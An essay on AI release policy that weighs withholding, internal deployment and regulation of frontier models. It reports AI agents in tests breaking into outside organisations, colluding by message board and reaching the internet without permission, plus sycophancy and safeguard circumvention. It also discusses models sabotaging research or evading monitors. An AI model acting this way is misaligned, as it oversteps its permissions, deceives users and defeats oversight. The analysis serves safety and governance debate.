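| 1 million | 10% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 10% | 10 | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,000 |

The last row shows how much a developer would have to improve its safeguards by learning from use. If it goes from one million users to 100 million, its safeguards must become a hundred times better just to keep the expected harm the same. It is unlikely to learn a hundred times as much from the larger group, because later users mostly run into faults that earlier ones have already found. The developer may also learn of a misuse only after it has happened, which is tolerable for phishing emails but not for engineered diseases. Safeguards developed later don't help at all if the weights are already public.

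The formula leaves out some considerations that favour release. Wide access also helps defenders, who may make attacks less likely to succeed. Withholding a model prevents only the harm that people couldn't do without it, so it achieves little if they can get the same help from a rival's model. The formula also treats the 4,000 users as a random sample. A company that vets them can lower the risk further, although a leak would add people it has never vetted.

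The economist Robin Hanson doubted the premise that technology is letting ever smaller groups do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Nick Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that many people claimed this, but he had never seen a data series that showed it for guns, poison, germs or hacking. He also worried that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law.

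There is now some evidence against Hanson's doubt in the case of hacking. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations. But the list doesn't show whether the damage is growing, and none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. Most also happened while the companies were testing their own models, so keeping the models from the public would not have prevented those break-ins.

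Bostrom left open whether the world is vulnerable in this way, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. He also doubted that secrecy could work for long. In his story of a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers the danger and wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the dangerous idea. Sooner or later, others will work it out anyway. Withholding therefore delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on how people use it.

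As a compromise for biology, Bostrom suggested having a few closely monitored providers sell DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. A hosted AI model that blocks dangerous requests is a similar arrangement. Bostrom also describes a danger in which powerful actors have strong incentives to use a destructive technology. Limiting access works less well against this danger because those actors are the most likely to keep their access.

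### MIRI's decision not to publish by default

Published ideas can be as hard to recall as released model weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, has applied the argument for holding models back to its own ideas. In 2018, it decided to keep its results internal unless it had a specific reason to publish them, usually an expected benefit to safety. MIRI explained the policy in its *2018 update* (2018) and confirmed in its *2018 in review* (2019) that the policy applied to its research overall.

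MIRI's new work aimed at what it called deconfusion, which means clarifying basic concepts about AI so that people can think about them without talking nonsense. A clearer understanding of how a mind reasons and pursues goals might help someone make AI safer, but it might also help them make it more powerful. MIRI thought researchers often couldn't tell in advance which it would do.

The institute's other reason was that some researchers were avoiding new ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas would be dangerous to share. If the institute kept everything private by default, they could pursue an idea first and decide later whether to publish it.

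Bostrom advised openness about safety methods only if it didn't reveal too much else. MIRI thought publishing its own safety research might, so its policy of withholding that research did not necessarily contradict his advice. But the policy meant that outsiders could neither correct the unpublished work nor build on it. A small institute is also exposed to the groupthink that Bostrom hoped outsiders would prevent.

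MIRI had no product to protect, so its policy of withholding research shows that people can have reasons for secrecy other than profit. It is hard to judge whether the policy made anyone safer, because the evidence would be in the research MIRI didn't publish.

### What companies held back in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic applied similar reasoning to finished models. They drew the line in different places.

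Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff and selected partners in cyber defence because of the model's hacking abilities. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, puts the number of partners at around forty. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei told a critic that models of this class became generally available only in June, once Anthropic had stronger safeguards against hacking. The wait was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers could use the same model to look for them. But Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic announced it.

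OpenAI was also worried about hacking, but instead of delaying all of GPT-6 Astra, it at first limited the model's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers. Ordinary users could still use the model for most work. The public loses less this way than through a long delay, but the approach relies on the model's refusals holding up when people try to get round them, and people had already got round Fable 5's safeguards.

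OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra to any customers. KTVU reported that the company made the decision on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Because the problem was misalignment, restricting access to trustworthy customers would not have solved it. Cancelling the release protected customers, but to protect its own systems, OpenAI would also have to limit what the model could do internally.

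On 30 November, Amodei described two delays at Anthropic, which some news reports treated as one. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to gain six weeks for better security and alignment. It also delayed the release of models it had already developed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic had found that these filters weren't yet good enough for more capable models.

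Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting even employees' access, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models, so they can examine them before public release.

The hold was narrower than the headlines suggested. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it covers some of the company's frontier models and that smaller-scale internal research will continue. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

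### Does withholding just protect the company's lead?

A company that holds back its best model can still use it for research, offer it to favoured customers and keep competitors from studying it. These benefits are a reason to check whether the company has given anything up. As with release, though, a commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument false.

A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for the public but trusted it to companies that were among its biggest potential customers. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the delayed pretraining, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for pretraining to begin.

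Investors did not seem to mind the delays. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. But Tech Trenches points out that the company was joining global stock indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In a reply that Constantin reports, he said that by being cautious with Mythos, the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

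This is more convincing as a claim about sales than about technology. Anthropic lost months in which it could have sold Mythos to the public, but its staff already had the model and could use it in their research. The pretraining delay is a better test because it holds up the next model. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had told investors in its October share prospectus about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which gives some reason to believe the delay is real.

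People should not have to judge a company's caution from its share prospectus. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also wanted companies to use the extra time to introduce serious preventive controls. A shared rule would weaken the complaint that companies hold models back out of self-interest, because they could no longer do so only when it suited them. It would also help with the problem Bostrom raised, because a developer that paused would be less likely to lose its lead to a rival.

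Supporters of restricted access can also reply that giving a model to selected outsiders is a middle course between secrecy and public release. Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do but limited access to few enough users to keep the risk of misuse low. Giving software security teams early access can also have lasting benefits, because any flaws they fix will be gone when the public gets the model.

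This is a good reply if the company chooses partners for what they can protect. A volunteer who maintains widely used code may need the model more than a large customer does. Anthropic could answer much of the commenter's complaint by publishing how it selects partners and including some who will never pay. Even then, a few months' head start would give far less protection against a model that could help someone design a disease than against one that could help them attack software. Defenders can often repair a software flaw quickly, but developing a vaccine takes much longer.

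## The case against powerful models used only inside their companies

A company that withholds a dangerous model from the public usually keeps using it internally. Often the most valuable use is research on the next model, where a fault could do more damage than almost anywhere else, perhaps even more than if the model were released. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model doing this work could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's code or poison its successor's training data.

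The danger of using powerful models only inside their companies depends partly on how much AI already contributes to AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had earlier reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. METR's lower figure is probably the better guide to the speed of progress, because a researcher who writes code four times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

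People who share this worry disagree about the remedy. Some want companies to tell outsiders more about their internal models, some want companies to release a model before using it to build another, and some want them to slow or stop development.

### What Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would lead to

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, argued against secrecy in April 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that the first company to build AGI would hide it for months while using it to automate research, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder to catch up, and a government shutdown. He also thought AGI would be easier to hide than earlier secret projects, because AI would do much of the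 work that once needed people.

If a company used a powerful AI only internally, only a few dozen people would be responsible for making it trustworthy and checking whether they had succeeded. An equally small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. For example, they might have to decide whether to spend time and money retraining the AI so that researchers could follow its high-level thinking, even if this made the model weaker. Or the AI might behave well in every test, and someone would have to decide whether it was pretending. The people making these decisions would already have approved the training methods, so they would have a motive to believe the methods had worked.

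Kokotajlo compares this with SpaceX, which simulates each Starship rocket launch using well-understood physics and decades of measurements. The rockets kept failing anyway, and each time the company corrected its simulations and tried again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training, and they can't reliably measure those goals afterwards. They also may not get to try again. Some faults would lead an AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them. One such fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers.

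Outsiders can help find such faults. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But finding a fault does not oblige anyone to fix it, and Kokotajlo accepts that even with more openness the same small group would make the final decisions. He hopes the group would at least hear from a more representative range of people first.

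His other worry is that even if the AI were perfectly safe, the people controlling it could tell it to help them take over the US government, and later the world. He thinks they would also face smaller temptations. For example, leaders who feared a trial for earlier reckless decisions might ask their AI how to avoid one, and the answer might be to stay in power. He predicts that they would tell the President about the project early, because a President who was part of the secret would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. This is a guess about how particular people would behave. Still, better safety research can't resolve his worry about power, because an AI that reliably obeys its owners makes them more powerful.

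Kokotajlo also thinks secrecy would be least effective against the foreign governments it is supposed to keep out. He expects China's government to learn what American companies are doing even if the American public does not, much as Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress knew little. Learning that a model exists is different from stealing it, so a company can publish what its model can do and still guard the weights closely, as he recommends.

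### Why he stopped opposing openness

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity, for reasons close to Bostrom's. He thought it would intensify the race to build AGI, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power.

He gave three reasons for changing his mind. First, he now thought that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, so announcing a milestone would make little difference, and that a serious slowdown would need international agreement. Second, he thought he had been wrong to treat openness as a choice between publishing a model's weights and code and keeping everything secret. A company could tell the public what its systems can do and let scientists study them without giving terrorists the weights. Third, he thought he had taken concentrated power too lightly. He had wanted good people to get to AGI first, but he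 came to think that even they would be tempted to abuse that much power.

Kokotajlo's claim about the race looks weaker now than it did in April 2025. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 and Anthropic delayed its next model, so the leading companies do not always go as fast as they can. That leaves them room to speed up, and news of a rival's progress might make them do so. Kokotajlo's other two reasons don't depend on how hard companies are racing. Bostrom distinguished sharing source code from sharing plans and safety methods, so the openness Kokotajlo wants is compatible with much of the case for holding models back.

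He first proposes that chief executives say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Voluntary commitments and regulations would then make it hard to break the promise unnoticed. Once a company's models reached set scores on certain tests, it would publish its best internal results on every important ability. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to all the models it was still using internally, so they could look for misalignment and do safety research. It would publish a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that its work does not endanger the public. Anyone could comment on it, and employees could criticise it publicly without asking permission.

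Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking safety cases and studying the models. He admits that some bad actors would learn things sooner. Access for 10,000 researchers would also be hard to police. Anthropic reportedly failed to keep an unauthorised group out of Mythos Preview even with only about forty partners. A company could monitor each account and cut off any that were misused, but a spy among the researchers could do some harm before the company noticed. Kokotajlo's other proposals carry less of this risk because they share information about the model without giving access to it.

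### How far ahead are the internal models?

Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier ability first existing and its developer announcing it. Two known cases suggest he was roughly right, depending on what one measures. GPT-4 was released six months after internal use began. Mythos Preview was announced six weeks after internal use began, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, after three and a half months. Public access therefore came within Kokotajlo's range, but the announcement probably came sooner than he expected. Both gaps would be somewhat longer if counted from when the ability first appeared in training.

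The same lead in months can mean a small or large gap in ability, depending on how fast models are improving. If some measure of ability doubles every eight months, a company that is four months ahead of what the public can use has a model about 1.4 times as capable by that measure. If the measure doubles every two months, the same lead makes its model four times as capable.

Patel expects the gap in months to grow too. Before releasing a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks such as designing slides, which do little for AI research. All this slows work on the next model. If each new release puts more people out of work, releases may become unpopular enough to provoke a government reaction. The leading company might also expect to earn much more by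 reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from frontier AI companies and universities. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked what companies would do with models that could substantially speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and the other six expected something in between or thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

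Their reasons were mostly commercial. In 12 interviews, researchers said that releasing such a model would help competitors. In 10, they said that companies would rather use scarce computing power for their own research than for serving customers. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. But in 10 interviews, researchers also mentioned financial pressure to release. A startup founder pointed out that AI companies must raise enormous sums every year and show investors growing revenue.

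These percentages come from a small and unusual group. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, who were not chosen at random, and interviewed participants in August and September 2025. They used an AI model, Claude, to sort the answers into categories. They also report that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. This number may be higher because the prediction is weaker, since a company can reserve more for itself and still release something.

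Events in 2026 fit the in-between answers best. Some of the researchers expected companies to sell weaker versions of their models and keep the full ones, and Anthropic has done something close to that with Fable and Mythos. Anthropic keeps releasing models because it needs revenue, but that doesn't require releasing everything its own researchers can use.

### Patel's 90 days in public

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The period might start at 60 to 90 days and later become much longer. Patel's 90-day rule, published two days after Amodei's proposal, amends it by requiring the model to be in public use while the company waits.

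Before companies release a model, Patel wants them to make sure that it is honest and build safeguards against its helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would even let them make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to improve their own models while American companies waited. Anthropic could have satisfied his rule by releasing Fable before using Mythos for its research. If the rule bound the whole industry, he thinks it would alert governments and the public, reduce racing, stop the leading company from becoming far more powerful than everyone else, and give companies time to correct alignment faults.

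The amendment could have added 15 weeks or more to the wait for Mythos Preview. A 90-day waiting period that began when staff started using the model on 24 February 2026 would have ended on 25 May. If Fable 5 counted as the public version, Patel's 90 days would have begun on 9 June and ended on 7 September, or later if the weeks when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 did not count. Anthropic could have shortened the delay only by releasing a model sooner.

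If a company couldn't work on its next model until it had released the current one, its researchers would have a reason to want good public safeguards quickly. But the company might also be tempted to release the model before the safeguards were ready, so someone outside the company would have to decide whether they were good enough.

Letting Fable stand in for Mythos has a more basic problem. Public users would be testing a restricted version, and if it refused to do AI research, they would learn little about how the unrestricted version behaves when it designs experiments or edits training code. Kokotajlo's proposal avoids this problem because his outside researchers would study the models that the company actually uses, so the two ideas work better together than either does alone.

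The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested nearly the reverse in June 2026, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance, but a rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would then bar that rival from using its new model for frontier research, but everyone else could use it to build the next. The rule would spread power more evenly, but the frontier could still advance as the lead passed between companies. Howard does not want to slow AI down, and offered the idea as a test for those who say they do.

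### Is public use the easier problem?

Patel claims that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor. If so, safety could never be a good reason for a company to use a model in its research but keep it from the public. He compares doing so to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby.

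A company would have to solve the problem of hostile users before releasing a model to the public, but not, or not to the same degree, before using it for its own research. Imagine a model that obeys every request perfectly, including a request to design a deadly germ. Releasing it to millions of people would be disastrous because some of them would make that request, but a small team of trustworthy researchers could use it fairly safely.

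Companies already rely on this difference when they run helpful-only models internally. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much more an internal model may be able to do than a public one.

| | Public use | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Many, mostly anonymous | Employees, though one of them could abuse the model |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters and limits on use | Often weaker, sometimes with no refusals at all |
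| What the model can reach | Little of the developer's own infrastructure | Sometimes the company's code, training runs and other AI systems |
| Changes after testing | Fairly stable versions | Frequent retraining and new connections to other systems |

A company that uses a model only internally needs to worry less about its users and more about the model itself. It also needs to worry about insiders, because an employee who can rewrite the model's instructions might do more damage than many ordinary users.

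Patel's main example is monitoring. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, nobody should trust them to catch a group of AI agents secretly sabotaging the next model. The two tasks are less alike than he suggests, because a company could have a poor filter for dangerous biology but a good separate system for checking changes to training code. But he is right that sabotage is probably harder to catch. Someone asking for help with a biological weapon usually knows little about the filter, while a model that works on the company's own systems might learn how the monitors work and even get the chance to change them.

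Patel's argument is therefore strong when a company withholds a model because it is misaligned, and weaker when the company is worried about misuse. GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised behaviour, for example, is a reason to keep it away from research on its successor as well as from the public. Mythos Preview's hacking skills were dangerous mainly because attackers could use them, and vetted employees are much less likely to misuse them. Anthropic would still have needed good evidence that the model would not use those skills against the company's systems on its own initiative.

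### Slower development, or none

The remaining proposals restrict what companies may build or how fast. Amodei's waiting period is one of five parts of a plan for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, and a requirement to meet safety standards before advancing further. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained why he wants to slow down. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By this reasoning, waiting after training a model is better than never training it.

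Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen it, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Tech Trenches notes that the rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and that the company decides what qualifies.

Even if AI could design and train a successor instantly, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait 26. While a new generation still takes months to build, the wait delays a company by much less than its full length, because researchers can use the previous model to prepare the next one. Anthropic's rule therefore restricts development only lightly now, and would still be loose if self-improvement became rapid. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, made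 a similar complaint about the longer wait that Amodei proposed for the industry. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit how capable a model may become before safety research catches up. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes to measure ability by how well a model predicts text. Developers show the model text that it did not see in training, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

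L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

OpenAI scored GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on a measure where lower scores mean better prediction, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. One of its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade, at a score of about 0.76. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and that model. New abilities that OpenAI had not predicted appeared during this seemingly modest improvement. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

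He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning models write out before they answer. Companies could not avoid this limit by keeping a model internal. He also wants frontier developers to agree on standards for testing a model and challenging its safety case before anyone, including staff, uses it.

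The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Mint's *Explained* reports that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its score. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Pachocki has also not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that the more precisely a threshold is defined, the less it matches the danger it is meant to prevent.

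OpenAI did at least disclose its internal scores, which Pachocki published even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Kokotajlo thanked him and added that this was more than Anthropic had done (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. If nobody can control such a system, it makes little difference whether a company sells it or uses it only internally, so a ban is a natural conclusion for people who think control is impossible or a long way off.

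Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has not explained the last claim. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company took part. If Amodei would, his real objection is that others would not stop, which an agreement everyone could verify would address. If he would not, he is relying on his belief that safe development is possible, and he needs a much better argument for it.

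Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, who work at Kokotajlo's organisation, doubt that regulators can judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future. Common Dreams reports that they fear companies would keep acting dangerously, but with official approval. Their objection is also relevant to the safety cases that Kokotajlo wants companies to publish. However, critics can keep challenging a published safety case, whereas official approval may end the debate.

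To enforce a ban, the government would still have to look inside companies to find out who was training large models and what those models could do. Otherwise, a company could secretly break the ban and gain a great advantage over those that obeyed. Waiting periods and perplexity limits would need similar checks.

### What the law already requires

Kwon and Casper studied how the main American and European rules treat models that companies use internally. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, have nearly identical provisions on internal use. In Europe, a code of practice accompanies the AI Act and sets out what signatories must do.

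| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Explicit | Explicit, for models with a link to New York | Probable, when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use |
| Regular reports | Confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk | Confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk | A general safety framework, with detailed reports for models placed on the market |
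| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Other sources of information | Protection for some whistleblowers | Registration of large developers every two years | Power to request further documents |

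Both American laws require large developers to describe publicly how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", which might refer to how many employees use the model, how long they use it, or how much of the company's work depends on it. A company could therefore delay its review by describing months of heavy use as an experiment.

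In Europe, the uncertainty is whether the AI Act covers internal models. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to develop commercial models should not qualify. They also point to a passage that treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Nobody has yet tested this reading, but if regulators accept it, they might be able to demand the detailed reports for internal models too.

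Companies can also change internal models faster than they have to report the changes. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March, the system may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. In America and Europe, the company largely decides which changes are important.

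Regulators also have few ways to check what they receive. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither provides for independent verification. Mowshowitz adds that a company can treat such reports as a formality. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 but actually follows a separate policy.

A federal bill proposed in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights. If the developer did not comply, the bill would forbid it from releasing the model but could not stop it from using the model internally. Officials would also need to know that a secret model existed before they could ask for it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

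Charnock and colleagues suggest an easier improvement, which is for companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use of AI changes significantly. Companies that will not disclose everything on the longer list should at least say how their internal models differ in ability from their public ones, what safeguards they use, which worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Comparing internal and public models would give outsiders regular evidence of a gap they now have to infer from a few release dates. This evidence would still depend on the company's honesty unless someone independent could inspect the models, and a report could arrive after the company had already used a new model to build the next one.

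## What public use reveals that testing before release does not

At least one good example supports OpenAI's claim that real use exposes faults missed in testing. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that the update had passed, so readers can see how much public use added.

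### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI shapes a model's manner partly through reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt several times, software scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer's total score combines several others, such as scores for accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked good separately, but together they reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

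Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the good results from the trial users and released the model.

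The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised virtually any idea its users had, and supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for about three days before the first correction, and about five before the rollback was complete.

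Public use led OpenAI to act on flattery by its model that its tests had missed, but other methods could probably have found the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written specification for its models has an entire section against flattery. A developer can test for behavior it has already written a rule against, and OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding such a test.

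Public feedback also helped cause the fault. The thumbs-up ratings had probably pushed the model towards agreeable answers, and the trial users then approved of the result. Perhaps people enjoy flattery in a single answer and object only once they notice the pattern. A company can collect a lot of information from its users and still draw the wrong conclusion.

The number of users matters more for rare faults than for common ones. If a fault appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that a test of n conversations includes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a hypothetical fault that appears once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so if each had one conversation, the fault would appear about 500 times that week. Somebody would still have to notice it, which is more likely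 for an insult than for a subtle error in medical advice. But the flattery in the April update was common enough that a few testers looking for it could probably have found it in an afternoon.

OpenAI could not easily have learned from tests how people were using ChatGPT. The company wrote that people had come to rely on it for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Flattery is much more dangerous in that setting than in a request for help with a spreadsheet. Testers can only try the uses they think of, so a company has to learn about the others from the public. This seems to be the best evidence for iterative deployment in the episode. However, OpenAI could have learned much of it from people using the previous version, so it is a better argument for having some model in public use than for releasing the strongest one.

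### Misuse on a live service

Testers can also only imitate attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity on its own service in September and closed the accounts. Testing could have shown that the model could help with hacking, but not who would try it, what they would be after or how they would disguise their requests.

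Some of the break-ins had already succeeded by the time Anthropic learned this. It probably would not have learned it from vetted users, because vetting is meant to keep attackers out. But friendly experts can find weaknesses in a model's safeguards, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable 5, and Anthropic could have given them the model before its release.

### Harm from models in internal tests

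In the summer of 2026, models did damage outside their companies without any member of the public using them. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, called Internal Model 1 in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of this and other models, with fewer safeguards than it gives its public ones. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant many of these agents to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

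Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's systems. OpenAI connected this to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

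OpenAI could have discovered the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff repaired the affected system and resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

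OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. By the time Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the break-in.

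So keeping a model inside a company does not necessarily contain it, but public release would not obviously have prevented these attacks either. OpenAI's agents were working together in large numbers, with a huge amount of computing power, on tasks that were sometimes impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Ordinary customers rarely create such conditions. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. If so, the public would have seen nothing wrong. Patel's 90-day rule would not have helped with the tests themselves, because it restricts using a model to build its successor.

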